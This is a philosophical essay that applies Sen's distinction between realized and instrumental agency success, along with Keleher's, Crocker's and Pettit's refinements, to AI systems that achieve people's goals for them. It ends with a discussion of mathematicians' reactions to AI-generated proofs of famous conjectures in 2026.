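# Realized and instrumental agency success when AI achieves people's goals

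## Sen's distinction between goals that are met and goals one meets oneself

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen distinguishes realized agency success from instrumental agency success. A person has realized agency success when one of her goals is achieved, whether or not she helped achieve it. She has instrumental agency success when she plays an active part in achieving it. If she wants a war to end, for example, she has realized success when the fighting stops, but instrumental success only if she helped stop it.

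Sen drew this distinction in *Inequality Reexamined* (1992), under the heading "Agency, Instrumentality and Realization". It is part of the capability approach, which economists and philosophers use to judge how people's lives are going and how societies treat them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) traces the approach to articles in which Sen criticized two common measures of how well a person is doing, her resources and her pleasure or happiness. One of his cases has two people with the same resources, one of whom uses a wheelchair. She can reach fewer places and must spend part of her money on the chair, so equal resources leave her worse off. Equalizing pleasure wouldn't fix this if she is easy to please and the other person is not, because the extra money would then go to the other person. Sen proposed looking instead at what people are able to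 do and to be.

A person's own life can go well while the causes she cares about go badly, or the reverse. Sen worked out this difference in his 1984 Dewey Lectures, published in the *Journal of Philosophy* in April 1985 as *Well-being, Agency and Freedom* (Sen 1985). After an opening lecture on the kinds of information that moral judgements should draw on, he gave one lecture on well-being and one on agency. His abstract describes them as two perspectives on a person, "neither of which can subsume the other".

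### Why agency is separate from well-being

People sometimes pursue goals that don't improve their own well-being. *Concepts and Measures of Agency* (Alkire, 2008) describes someone who volunteers late into the evening at a homeless shelter. The evening advances one of her goals but lowers her well-being, because it leaves her tired and anxious. Alkire also cites Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery in the United States and wrote that once he could read, the thought of freedom was always there "to torment me with a sense of my wretched condition". Learning to read made him unhappier, but it also awakened the goal of freedom, which he later achieved.

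Such cases fit badly with the standard economic picture of a person, who does something only if she herself gains more than she loses. In *A Common Good Approach to Development*, edited by Nebel, Garza-Vázquez and Sedmak (2022), Oscar Garza-Vázquez points to people who recycle when it costs them more, give up flights they would have enjoyed, or join protests that put them in danger. Sen's concept of agency allows for such choices.

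The two perspectives still overlap a good deal. Hicks (2004) observes in *Inequalities, Agency, and Well-being* that a person's own well-being is usually one of her main goals. She can also benefit when a goal that concerns other people is achieved. Keleher (2007), in *Empowerment and International Development*, describes a woman whose well-being rises when she learns that her sister's operation went well, or that a distant country where she knows nobody has reached a peace agreement. Keleher borrows a diagram of three nested circles from David Crocker, a philosopher of development. The outermost circle contains everything a person chooses to do. The middle circle contains the choices that raise or lower her own well-being, and the innermost contains those that affect her standard of living, such as her nutrition and health.

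An agency goal is anything a person has considered and decided to pursue or promote, whether or not it benefits her. Keleher's examples include being well nourished, owning a sports car, protecting the environment and "the demise of her enemies". The person must have chosen the goal for herself, although other people may share it. Alkire uses a narrower definition. She quotes Sen's warning that not everything that appeals to a person belongs in the account of her agency, and she takes him to mean that only goals people value and *have reason to* value belong there. This would exclude murder, and Alkire accepts that researchers therefore cannot use the concept to study oppression or cruelty. Under either definition, one can ask whether a goal came about and who brought it about.

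### Achievement and freedom

Sen's other distinction is between what a person achieves and what she is free to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with voting. A woman may have the legal right to vote but live 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station, with no transport. Another may live close to a polling station in a country that bars women from voting. Neither has the real freedom to vote. Someone who has both the right and the transport but stays at home on election day has the freedom without the achievement. Counting votes cast would not distinguish her from the two women who were unable to vote.

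Sen applies the contrast between achievement and freedom to both well-being and agency, which gives four concepts. Keleher (2014), in *Sen and Nussbaum*, sets them out in a grid adapted from Crocker's *Ethics of Global Development*. The version here puts her definitions in plainer words, with an example for each.

| | Well-being | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| **Achievement** | *Well-being achievement*: how well a person's life is in fact going for her. She eats enough and is in good health. | *Agency achievement*: her success in the pursuit of all her considered goals. The shelter where she volunteers stays open, as she wanted. |
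| **Freedom** | *Well-being freedom*: her real opportunity to live well. She can afford good food and reach a doctor, whether or not she does so. | *Agency freedom*: her freedom to pursue and achieve whatever she regards as important. She can join a protest against an injustice, at some risk to herself. |

In the capability literature, well-being achievements are called "functionings" and well-being freedoms are called "capabilities". Garza-Vázquez treats well-being freedom as a part of agency freedom, since living well is one of the many things a person may want the freedom to achieve. He argues that many other scholars have reduced agency to free choice plus success in getting what one chose, and have neglected the process by which people get it. Sen's distinction between realized and instrumental success is one way to bring that process back into the concept of agency.

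### Two kinds of agency success

Keleher quotes Sen's description of agency achievement as a person's "success in the pursuit of the totality of her considered goals and objectives". This could mean that the things she pursued came about, or that she brought them about, and Sen has a separate term for each. Realized agency success, in another passage Keleher quotes, holds "irrespective of the part I manage to personally play in bringing about the achievement". Instrumental agency success depends on the part the person plays. "Instrumental" here means that the person was instrumental in the result, not that the goal is a means to some further end.

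One can write the two definitions as a list of conditions:

1. The person holds the goal.
2. The goal comes about.
3. She played an active part in bringing it about.

Realized success requires only that she holds the goal and that it comes about, while instrumental success requires all three conditions. Every instrumental success is therefore also a realized success, but many realized successes are not instrumental.

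In Keleher's example, a woman wants the violence in two countries, A and B, to end. The two conflicts are unconnected. She takes part in the peace process in country A but has no involvement in country B, and peace comes to both. She has realized agency success in both countries, because she wanted peace in each and each got it. She has instrumental agency success only in country A. If the talks in country A had failed, she would have had neither kind of success there, however hard she had worked. If she had never thought about country B, the peace there would not have counted as a success of hers.

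An outsider cannot always tell from a person's circumstances whether she has had either kind of success, because both depend on her goals. Alkire imagines two people who own the same amount of land and the same tools. The first loves farming and hopes to die on the land. The second would like to live in the city and play the guitar, but stays because his parents are growing old. They would score equally on a survey that measured agency by land and tools, though only the first has the working life she wants.

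The requirement of an active part is the loosest of the three. Keleher requires "some role" and gives no minimum. Her examples for country A are starting a campaign for peace and lobbying politicians. She keeps a stronger term, control freedom, for the woman who personally negotiates the cease-fire and makes sure it takes place. Instrumental success therefore includes both the chief negotiator and one campaigner among thousands, provided that the campaigner's work contributed to the result.

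Keleher imagines a voter who intends to vote for a certain candidate, but at the polling station that candidate's armed supporters force her to do so. Although she casts the vote she wanted to cast, Keleher denies that this is an agency achievement. She relies on Sen's later writing, in which forcing someone to do what she would have done anyway violates her freedom in the process, though she adds that she knows of no place where he addresses the point directly. If she is right, a person must act freely, as well as play an active part, for the result to be her agency achievement.

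Sen's interest in who achieves a goal came largely from the study of poor countries. Garza-Vázquez describes a long period in which development meant higher national income, which outside experts were to deliver through liberalized markets and private enterprise. Even where such a programme gave people what they wanted, they did little to bring it about. Sen's *Development as Freedom* (1999) challenges this approach by contrasting the agent, who acts and brings about change, with what Hicks calls the patient, whom others act on, though for her benefit. Sen held that one can fault even a society with high living standards if it keeps people from speaking freely or from taking part in public decisions.

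Sen keeps both realized and instrumental success, and the woman in Keleher's example shows why someone might. She wanted peace for country B, and she got it. Keleher herself thinks a goal that comes about without the person's involvement is not a success of her agency at all. Sen also has a concept of effective freedom, which means getting what one would choose because one would choose it, even if others operate the controls. Some goals include the person doing something herself, so nobody else can meet them for her. For example, someone who wants to climb a mountain has not done so if a helicopter sets her down on the summit.

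For many of the other goals, a person who can find nobody to do the work has to do it herself, so when one of them is met, she tends to have both kinds of success. AI systems that do the work for her could give her realized success without instrumental success. Suppose that she holds ten goals and achieves four of them by working alone, which gives her four realized successes and four instrumental ones. Now suppose that AI systems take over much of the work, and that nine of the ten goals are met but she plays an active part in only two. Her realized successes rise from four to nine, while her instrumental successes fall from four to two. Sen's definitions allow this, because instrumental successes can't outnumber realized ones but can be far fewer. If AI brings about far more of what people want while they do less of the work themselves, are they succeeding more as agents, or less?

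## Whether a goal met without one's own effort counts as agency

If realized success isn't agency, AI systems that meet more of people's goals while people do less don't make those people more successful as agents. Keleher argues that realized success isn't agency when the person was in no way a purposive cause of the result.

### The chocolate cake

Keleher gives the example of Alex, who wants chocolate cake, and Bailey, who bakes one. Bailey may have done it by coincidence, to please somebody else, or by mistake, having meant to make a carrot cake and opened the wrong packet. Bailey may even have wanted to thwart Alex, believing that she was dieting for her health and hoping to tempt her off the diet. Alex still gets the cake she wanted, so by Sen's definition she has realized agency success. Keleher finds this hard to accept because only Bailey acted, and the event doesn't reflect any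 power of Alex's. Keleher would count the cake towards Alex's well-being, or as some other sort of achievement.

Keleher is surely right that Alex has not exercised any agency, but it is less clear whether Sen thinks otherwise. In a footnote to her dissertation, she concedes that she knows of no passage where Sen explicitly describes all realized success as agency achievement. She infers it from the name he chose and from his general treatment of the idea. But in that name, "agency" may only indicate which goals to count, and "realized" may only mean that they came about. Realized success would then measure how far a person's goals have been met, whether or not she did anything to meet them. Keleher comes close to this reading when she allows that such events may be realizations of a person's agency goals, though not exercises of her agency.

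Classifying these cases under well-being would also lose information. In a variation on the example, Bailey wrongly believes that Alex would prefer tiramisu and makes that, and Alex enjoys it more than she would have enjoyed the cake. Her well-being rises although her goal is not met. A woman who once volunteered at a homeless shelter may move abroad and never hear that it stayed open, as she had hoped. Her goal is met, but her life goes no better for it, and she did nothing to keep the shelter open after she left. Recording only her well-being and her own actions would miss that her goal was met, so realized success seems worth keeping as a measure, as long as nobody reads it as a record of what the person did.

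Part of the difficulty may be that Sen's concept of agency changed. In *Agency, functioning, and capability* (2008), Crocker traces how it evolved from an empirical concept of human motivation to an ethical ideal of autonomy and action. Realized success fits a concept of motivation, since people care about many things they can't influence. It fits poorly with *Development as Freedom*, which describes an agent as someone who brings about change. In objecting, Keleher in effect judges a definition from 1992 by this more demanding standard.

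### Acting through other people

Crocker would replace Sen's terms, realized and instrumental agency success, with direct and indirect agency, both of which require some effort and action from the person. Keleher illustrates the distinction with the example of getting a letter from Washington to Kampala. Someone who carries the letter there by hand exercises direct agency, while someone who addresses and mails it exercises indirect agency. The person who mails it controls very few of the steps that take it to Kampala, but it arrives because of something she did, and as she intended.

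Crocker (2008), in *Hunger, Capability, and Agency-oriented Development*, describes agents as deliberating, deciding, acting and making a difference in the world. They can accept help without losing agency as long as it respects and promotes their autonomy. He applies this to famine relief, where a government can either herd hungry people into camps and hand out food, or pay them to work on public projects so that they can buy food. Either may keep them alive, but Crocker follows Sen in preferring wages, partly because they let people stay at home and act for themselves. He accepts that handing food to passive recipients may be indispensable in extreme emergencies.

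This does not mean that people should control as much as possible. Keleher's letter writer would gain nothing from having to choose which Washington airport her letter leaves from. Sen warns that adding trivial options can deprive people of "a peaceful and unbothered life". By the same reasoning, a traveller loses no agency worth having when an AI assistant picks the train connections for a journey she has decided to make. Keleher contrasts the letter writer, who leaves the routing to others but keeps the decision that matters to her, with a woman who has a nice house, good clothes and plenty to eat but little control over any of them. This woman may not be free to choose what she wears or to invite anyone for a meal, and she may lose everything when her husband dies.

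### Getting a result because one would choose it

Effective freedom lies between posting a letter and happening to receive a cake. Keleher finds three conditions for it in Sen's work:

1. The person's goal is achieved.
2. Whoever operates the controls acts in line with what she would have chosen.
3. They do so because she would have chosen it.

Alex therefore has effective freedom if Bailey bakes the cake because Alex would choose it, but not if Bailey bakes it after opening the wrong packet. Keleher also imagines a political representative who works for peace in a distant country because her constituents want it. Her success increases their effective freedom, but it would not if she worked for peace only because she had a financial interest in a petroleum company that stood to profit. The constituents' wishes must be one of her motives, though not necessarily the only one.

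Keleher counts having a goal met without one's own effort as a form of agency, so her view is less strict than the cake example suggests. In her view, a person can be a cause of a result simply by wanting it, if somebody else acts on that want. Her dissertation likens effective freedom to Crocker's indirect agency, but the two differ when the person does nothing. In one of her examples, a family carries out a dead man's will, and he did at least write it. A constituent whose representative infers her wishes from polls she never answered has taken no action. Crocker's indirect agency requires some action, so it would exclude her, while Keleher holds that the representative's success enhances the constituent's agency freedom.

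AI systems could meet a person's goals in any of these ways. Suppose a woman wants her local council to reopen a closed footpath. She might ask an AI system to prepare and file the application. A system that handles her correspondence might file one unasked because her messages indicate that she would want it. A delivery company's system, unconnected to her, might get the path reopened to shorten a route. Or a system might apply on her behalf, and the council might refuse. The table below adapts Keleher's comparison of realized success with effective freedom to these cases and adds a column for Crocker's indirect agency.

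| What happens | Realized agency success | Effective freedom | Indirect agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system applies on her instruction, and the path reopens. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A system applies unasked because she would want it to, and the path reopens. | Yes | Yes | No: she took no action. |
| A company's system gets the path reopened to shorten a delivery route. | Yes | No | No |
| A system applies for her sake, and the council refuses. | No | Perhaps, but only if having the system work for her was itself one of her goals. | No: the path stays closed. |

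Keleher writes "perhaps" because she is guessing what Sen would say about a case in which Bailey bakes a cake for Alex's sake but burns it. Keleher herself thinks Bailey's attempt enhances Alex's agency even though it produces no cake. This is hard to reconcile with her first condition, that the goal be achieved.

Bailey has reasons for what he does, so we can easily say that he baked the cake *because* Alex would choose it. For software, it is more workable to ask what would have happened if the woman had wanted something else. A system is responding to her preference if it would have left the council alone, or lobbied against reopening, had she preferred to keep the path closed for the quiet. The delivery company's system would have done the same thing whatever she wanted. So would an assistant that pushed all its users towards the same result, even though some of them already wanted it.

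### Cohen's charge that Sen asks for too much activity

Keleher thinks Sen counts too many things as agency. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen made nearly the opposite complaint in 1993. He argued that Sen had an "athletic" image of the person, in which people live well only to the extent that they actively choose and work for what they have. Pettit's *Capability and Freedom* (2001) explains this charge and defends Sen against it.

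Goods such as food put people into states such as being nourished. Cohen, writing about well-being, agreed with Sen that these states matter. But a person can be in them without doing anything. A patient on a drip, for example, is nourished without choosing the food or feeding herself. In Cohen's view, Sen used "capability" for this whole range of benefits, then shifted to its narrower sense of something a person exercises. Cohen said this "overestimates the place of freedom and activity in well-being".

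Sen replied that he had never intended any athleticism. He pointed out that other people's choices and public policy can greatly help a person to live as she would like. He had given two examples ten years earlier. Police patrols serve the liberty of someone who doesn't want to be mugged, although the police are in control and she is not. Doctors serve an unconscious patient's liberty when they withhold a treatment she would have refused, even if they think this lowers her chance of recovery.

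Examples like these open Sen to an accusation from the other direction. According to Pettit, Cohen's *Amartya Sen's Unequal World* (1994) accused Sen of finding freedom where a person's preferences merely happened to be satisfied, which is close to Keleher's worry about the cake. Pettit doesn't defend Sen against this in general, but he thinks the police example withstands the accusation.

Pettit's defence of Sen distinguishes decisive choice from decisive preference. A person has a decisive *choice* when she picks an option and her picking it determines the result. She has a decisive *preference* when the way she is disposed to choose determines the result, whether or not she does the choosing. She must get what she prefers because she prefers it, so even getting it routinely isn't enough. Pettit thinks the police meet this standard if they prevent street crime because citizens want them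 to, and if citizens would force them to change their ways should they stop. Citizens don't have to exert themselves while the arrangement works. Pettit argues that Sen valued decisive preference and that Cohen mistakenly took him to value decisive choice.

Pettit also describes a kind of control he calls "virtual", in which a person accepts an arrangement only because it gives her what she prefers, and would review it if it stopped doing so. Someone could leave an AI assistant to run her correspondence on these terms, and her preferences would still decide what it sent. But she would need some way to notice when its letters no longer matched her wishes, and the power to change or dismiss it.

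### When the service depends on somebody's favour

Pettit also requires that a preference be decisive whatever its content. If a person gets A when she prefers A, but would still have got A had she preferred B, she is lucky and isn't free. If that counted as freedom, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. So if an assistant would apply to reopen the footpath but would refuse to help a user who wanted it closed, neither user's preference about the path is fully decisive.

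Pettit's other requirement is that the preference must not depend on anyone's favour. Sen doesn't state this explicitly, but Pettit argues that Sen's reasoning supports it. Pettit imagines a ruler, rich from oil, who decides on a whim to spend his income on his poorest subjects. The ruler pays for ample food, excellent teachers, subsidized helicopters and treatment in the best foreign hospitals. The subjects may decline any of it, and he will very probably go on paying. They live well and their preferences are satisfied, but Pettit denies that they have the capability to live well, because all this depends on the favour of a ruler who is in no way bound to continue.

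Cohen would disagree, because he held that whatever a person actually has counts as something she has access to, however she came to have it. Pettit suspects that Cohen overlooked cases like the ruler's. This reply relies on an intuition that a reader who thinks the subjects are doing splendidly may not share. The subjects' disadvantage is easier to see in a variation where they can secure or improve their benefits by flattering the ruler, his family and his favourites. Even if the flattery always works, they now have to arrange their behaviour around what pleases him.

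A company that can withdraw its AI service, or restrict what the service will do, has some of the ruler's power. While the service runs, its users may get what they want because they want it, which satisfies Keleher's conditions for effective freedom. They don't meet Pettit's stricter standard, because their preferences are decisive only as long as the company allows. This is true even if the company has a good record and sincerely intends to keep the service going. Users who avoid certain requests for fear of losing their accounts are already changing their behavior to stay in the company's favor, somewhat as the flatterers do with the ruler.

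Pettit allows that dependence on favour comes in degrees, and few companies are as free as his ruler. A contract may require a company to give notice, and the law may forbid it from cutting people off without a reason. A user who can take her records to another provider, or run a model on her own computer, also has much less to fear from any one company than a user with no alternative. Pettit holds that when agents serve someone under threat of dismissal, her preference controls them, and a provider that would lose a paying customer is in roughly that position. But the customer is in the weaker position when leaving would harm her far more than it would harm the company.

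If the provider withdraws the service, the footpath stays open, so the woman keeps that realized success. But she loses effective freedom over whatever she would have wanted the system to do next. If a goal needs continual work, such as keeping up a correspondence in a language she cannot read, the realized success may stop too.

Doing the work oneself does not guarantee independence either. A tenant farmer who ploughs, sows and harvests his field has instrumental success with every crop. But if his landlord can evict him at will, he depends on the landlord's favour as much as the ruler's subjects depend on the ruler's.

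## Whether people's goals are ever purely about outcomes

An AI system might reopen a footpath for a woman who only wants it open, but it could not achieve her goal for her if she wanted to win the footpath back herself. How much AI systems can achieve for people therefore depends on whether people want only an outcome or also want to bring it about themselves.

### Goals that include the person's own part

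An outcome-only goal is fully met once the desired outcome occurs, whoever brings it about. If someone wants a disease eradicated, that goal is met whether a charity, a government or an AI system stops the last outbreak. A participatory goal includes the person's own involvement, so nobody else can meet it for them. A father who wants to raise his daughter does not get what he wants if a boarding school raises her, even if she turns out just as he hoped.

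A goal can be about the person who holds it without being participatory, that is, without requiring her to act. Someone who wants to be cured of an illness wants something for herself, but a surgeon can cure her while she is unconscious.

Realized and instrumental success coincide for participatory goals. The father can't achieve his goal of raising his daughter unless he takes an active part in it, so if he has realized success, he has instrumental success too. An AI system can help him by explaining a rash or finding a school that suits her. But if it did so much that she grew up well with hardly any involvement from him, he would have neither form of success in his goal of raising her.

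Some goals require a group to act. People who want to win their country's independence may be disappointed if the colonial power leaves for reasons of its own, because they wanted "us" to win it. With these goals of joint participation, an individual member can have one form of success without the other. If a woman stayed at home throughout the struggle and her compatriots won it, she has realized success, because "we" won, but no instrumental success. She would have had neither if a foreign army had driven the colonial power out.

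When Sen introduces realized success in *Inequality Reexamined*, his examples are the independence of one's country and the elimination of famines. He treats both as things that can happen without the person's help. But he also defines agency achievement over all of a person's considered goals, which leaves room for goals that include her own part in bringing about the outcome. For example, one nationalist might want the country to be independent, while another in the same movement might want its people to free it.

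Many goals are partly about an outcome and partly about one's own role in achieving it. An aid worker may want a famine to end and also want to have helped end it. If rain ends the famine before she arrives, she gets most of what she wanted.

### End states and how they come about

One could object that every goal is about an outcome, since a world in which I climbed the mountain is an outcome too. Sen's *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) provides two terms that help address this objection. A culmination outcome is the end state alone, while a comprehensive outcome also includes the process and choices that led to it.

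Sen illustrates the difference with a guest who arrives at a garden party and spots the most comfortable chair. He would be delighted if the host steered him into it. Left to choose for himself, he takes a plainer chair, because he doesn't want to be the person who grabs the best one. His ranking, from best to worst, is:

1. the comfortable chair, chosen by the host
2. the plain chair, chosen by himself
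3. the comfortable chair, chosen by himself

No ranking of the chairs alone can represent the guest's choices, because the comfortable chair would have to come both above and below the plain one. The contradiction disappears if we rank pairs of a chair and the person who chooses it. On that ranking, the guest consistently picks the best comprehensive outcome open to him.

The same notation gives a stricter definition of an outcome-only goal. Let (*s*, *p*) be an end state *s* reached by a process *p*. A goal is outcome-only if, for any two processes *p* and *q*, (*s*, *p*) meets it exactly when (*s*, *q*) does. It is participatory if (*s*, *p*) never meets it unless *p* includes the person's own action. Some goals fit neither definition. For example, a voter who wants her candidate to win a fair election may care about the process without caring whether she herself campaigns.

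The guest in Sen's example would rather *not* play a part. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), Sen discussed a much graver case from the Indian epic *Mahabharata*. The warrior Arjuna believes that his side has the just cause, but he recoils from a battle in which he would kill his own relatives. He minds both that they would die and that he would be the one to kill them. The same can be true of more ordinary goals, as when a man wants his dying dog put down but doesn't want to do it himself. So a person who cares how a result comes about doesn't always want a larger part in it, and may be glad to leave the work to someone else.

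### Aristotle on wishing and choosing

There is an old argument that no agency goal is purely about outcomes. An agency goal is something a person has decided to pursue or promote, and Aristotle held that we can decide only on what we might bring about. In Book III, chapter 2 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he distinguishes choice from wish. We can wish for impossible things, such as never dying, or for things our own efforts can't affect, such as victory for a particular actor or athlete in a competition, but nobody chooses these things.

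On this view, a woman who decides to fight a famine has decided on something she will do. The end of the famine, apart from her efforts, is only something she wishes for. If agency goals are the things people decide on, each includes an action by the person whose goal it is, so "the famine ends" doesn't fully describe her goal.

A case from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm's *Freedom and Action* (1966) seems to support this. A man wants to inherit a fortune and believes that he will if he kills his uncle. This agitates him so much that he drives too fast and runs over a pedestrian, who happens to be the uncle. Suppose he had already decided to kill his uncle. Although the nephew did kill him, we would hesitate to say that he carried out his decision. A decision apparently succeeds only if the person acts on it, not merely if the intended result occurs.

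But the nephew also had a further goal of being rich, and he would have been just as rich if his uncle had died in his sleep. His decision was about his own action, while the goal behind it was only about the outcome. Aristotle allows for this in the same chapter, where he writes that wish is more for the end and choice more for the means. For example, we wish to be healthy and choose the things that will make us healthy.

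The famine case works the same way. If rain ends the famine in March, the aid worker cancels the convoy she had planned for April. Her goal hasn't failed, even though her plan is now pointless. If her goal had been wholly participatory, she would have had some reason to regret the rain, but it would be strange for an aid worker to regret it.

A defender of Aristotle's view could point out that people join campaigns of a million members, where one more person makes almost no difference. If they cared only about the result, they could stay at home and let the others achieve it. But perhaps they join out of duty or to stand with their friends. These motives suggest that they have a second goal alongside the first, but don't make the first goal participatory.

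Aristotle's distinction still matters for AI because it bears on which goals count as agency goals. If AI systems left people with nothing useful to do about a disease, someone who wanted it cured could no longer decide to promote the cure. She could only wish for it, like the spectator who wants a certain athlete to win. In the next chapter, Aristotle adds that what our friends do for us is in a sense done by us, since it starts with us. By that reasoning, a woman who asks an AI system to do something has still chosen it. But if a system works on the cure whether or not anybody asks, someone who wants the cure can only wish for it.

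### The substitution test

To find out which sort of goal a person has, we can ask whether she would be equally satisfied if someone else brought about the same result at no cost to her. If so, her goal is outcome-only. If not, the answer doesn't reveal how much her own part matters, so it helps to ask her to rate three cases: she brings about the result (*S*), someone else does (*O*), or nobody does (*N*). As long as she prefers *S* to *N*, the share of the value that depends on her own part is

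(*S* − *O*) / (*S* − *N*).

An aid worker who rates the three cases 100, 90 and 0 has a share of 0.1. A climber might give 100 to climbing the mountain, 5 to being flown to the top and 0 to staying at home, for a share of 0.95. The share can exceed 1. A scientist who would rather leave a problem unsolved than see a rival solve it might rate the cases 100, −20 and 0, for a share of 1.2.

These figures are invented, and real answers would be harder to interpret because replacing one way of reaching an outcome with another usually causes other losses. A weaver may hate the power loom only because it threatens her wages, so a fair test of whether she values weaving itself would have to keep paying her. Laboratory experiments can hold factors like wages fixed, but they rarely stay fixed in everyday life. The substitute may also be worse than the original. Someone who prefers her grandmother's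 soup to a factory's may do so only because it tastes better.

People also redescribe their goals after the event. A runner who loses may say that she only wanted to finish, and her answer to the test will then fit that description. She may have legitimately changed her goal, or she may be mistaken about what it was. What she said before the race is better evidence, but even that can mislead if nobody had thought of the other way to reach the outcome. A person who has never heard of helicopters will say that she wants to get to the top of the mountain without adding that she means on foot.

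### The theorems that AI proved in autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. Many mathematicians had wanted these conjectures settled, and nearly all of them got this result without contributing to the proof.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about how the prime numbers are distributed. As Scott Aaronson explains in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), it implies that primes turn up about as often as they would if each whole number *x* had an independent chance of 1/ln *x* of being prime. Up to one million, this rule predicts about 78,627 primes, and there are 78,498. The hypothesis limits the error to roughly the square root of the number one has counted up to. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model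 Claude of a more general form of the hypothesis. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that two organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed it the next day. Alpöge also had a version for human readers, which was 60,000 pages long, but he did not release it.

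Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about the determinant and the permanent, two ways of combining the entries of a square grid of numbers. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Computers can work out the determinant of a large grid quickly, but nobody knew a fast method for the permanent. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, describes the result in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Anthropic's proof shows that any method built from additions and multiplications needs at least 2^(*k*(log *n*)^(4/3)) steps to compute the permanent of a large *n*-by-*n* grid, where *k* is some positive constant. This grows faster than any polynomial, because a polynomial such as *n*³ can be written as 2^(3 log *n*), and (log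 *n*)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of log *n*.

OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that its models had already proved the local smoothing conjecture in October. The conjecture, posed in 1991, is about how sharply waves can focus.

### Wanting to know the answer

Aaronson recalls the mathematician David Hilbert's remark that if he woke after sleeping for a thousand years, his first question would be whether anyone had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Hilbert couldn't have hoped to prove it himself while asleep, so his wish, which has now come true, was only about the outcome, at least as he put it there.

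Fortnow has a similar wish about P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. It was still open in early December. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), he predicts that he won't live to see a proof "by man or machine", and adds that he would love to be wrong. He believes P and NP differ, but he would be even happier to learn that they are equal and that a fast method exists, because it could help cure diseases. He doesn't ask to find it himself. Since he also thinks nobody has a good approach to the problem, Aristotle might say Fortnow is wishing and not choosing.

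Complexity theorists also wanted to prove VP ≠ VNP because they expected it to help with P versus NP. It has now been proved, but most of that help has not followed. Fortnow calls the result a long-awaited step towards proofs that certain problems are hard, but finds no technique in the new proof that could handle ordinary computation in full. Aaronson, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), raised his confidence that P and NP differ only from 95 to 96 per cent.

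One group of researchers also wanted the proof to use a particular method. Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni began Geometric Complexity Theory, a programme to separate the permanent from the determinant using algebraic geometry and the mathematics of symmetry. Both AI proofs bypass this approach. Researchers who worked on the programme only to learn whether the two functions differ in difficulty now have their answer, but those who wanted geometry to explain why still don't have that explanation. Fortnow says he can't tell what will become of the programme.

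### Wanting to understand

A person can know that a theorem is true without knowing why. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls that as a new graduate student in 1985, he spent many hours on a handwritten proof of the switching lemma, until he felt he had checked every step. When he began to present it to his adviser, Michael Sipser, Sipser stopped him and asked for the intuition behind it. "I had nothing," Fortnow writes. He really understood the lemma only years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of it.

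The Riemann proof has put mathematicians in the same position as the young Fortnow. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Aaronson expects that mathematicians won't be satisfied until they can explain the ideas and reconstruct them for themselves, which he thinks will probably take years.

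The number theorist Frank Calegari mainly wants understanding from mathematics. In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), on his blog Persiflage, he greeted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with "Amazing!" and ended with "Now the work on RH can begin." He agrees with his colleague Jacob Tsimerman that people who do mathematics for personal glory are in the wrong place or time, while those who want understanding have much to look forward to. A few weeks earlier, in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it* (2026), he wrote that Roger Apéry's proof that the number ζ(3) is irrational has inspired him for more than thirty years. He cares little about the conclusion and a great deal about the deeper theory that the proof hints at.

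Understanding a proof is a participatory goal, because nobody can do it on Calegari's behalf, but AI can make it easier. Fortnow points out that a reader who gets stuck can now ask an AI system for help, and he finds that Claude writes up proofs better than the OpenAI model that produced hundreds of them in October. His co-blogger, Bill Gasarch, predicts in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that humans will eventually read the AI proofs, understand them and produce enlightening versions, though he says several times that this will take time. If he is right, mathematicians will have both forms of success in this goal, with AI's help.

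De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof must by definition be intelligible and give people insight. On that definition, the hypothesis has not yet been proved, and anyone who wanted it proved has not yet got what she wanted. It seems clearer to separate proof from understanding. The hypothesis has been proved and Hilbert's question has been answered, but Calegari's work remains to be done.

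### Wanting to be the one who proves it

Few people who reacted publicly said outright that they had wanted to prove these theorems themselves. Aaronson tells a story about the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who feared that his ship might sink and sent his colleagues a telegram claiming to have proved the Riemann hypothesis. If he drowned, the world might believe that the proof was lost with him. In the version mathematicians more often tell, Hardy was joking that God would never let him die with so much undeserved credit. Both versions are about credit, which a person can receive without proving anything.

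On October 6, OpenAI released more than 700 papers of AI-generated mathematics. Calegari quotes Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal in 2022, as writing that the release claimed proofs of every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public. Duminil-Copin had expected a few of them. "Not all at once," he wrote. "Not with such nonchalance." He sounds like someone who has lost something, which wouldn't make sense if he had only wanted the problems solved, because then October 6 would have been the best day of his career. His words don't settle whether he had hoped to prove the results himself, watch his field work towards them, or have problems left to give his students.

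Aaronson mentions that in November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. They credited an OpenAI model with the main ideas. Aaronson's wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on the problem. If she wanted to know whether such a method exists, she now does, but if she wanted to be the first to find one, she no longer can.

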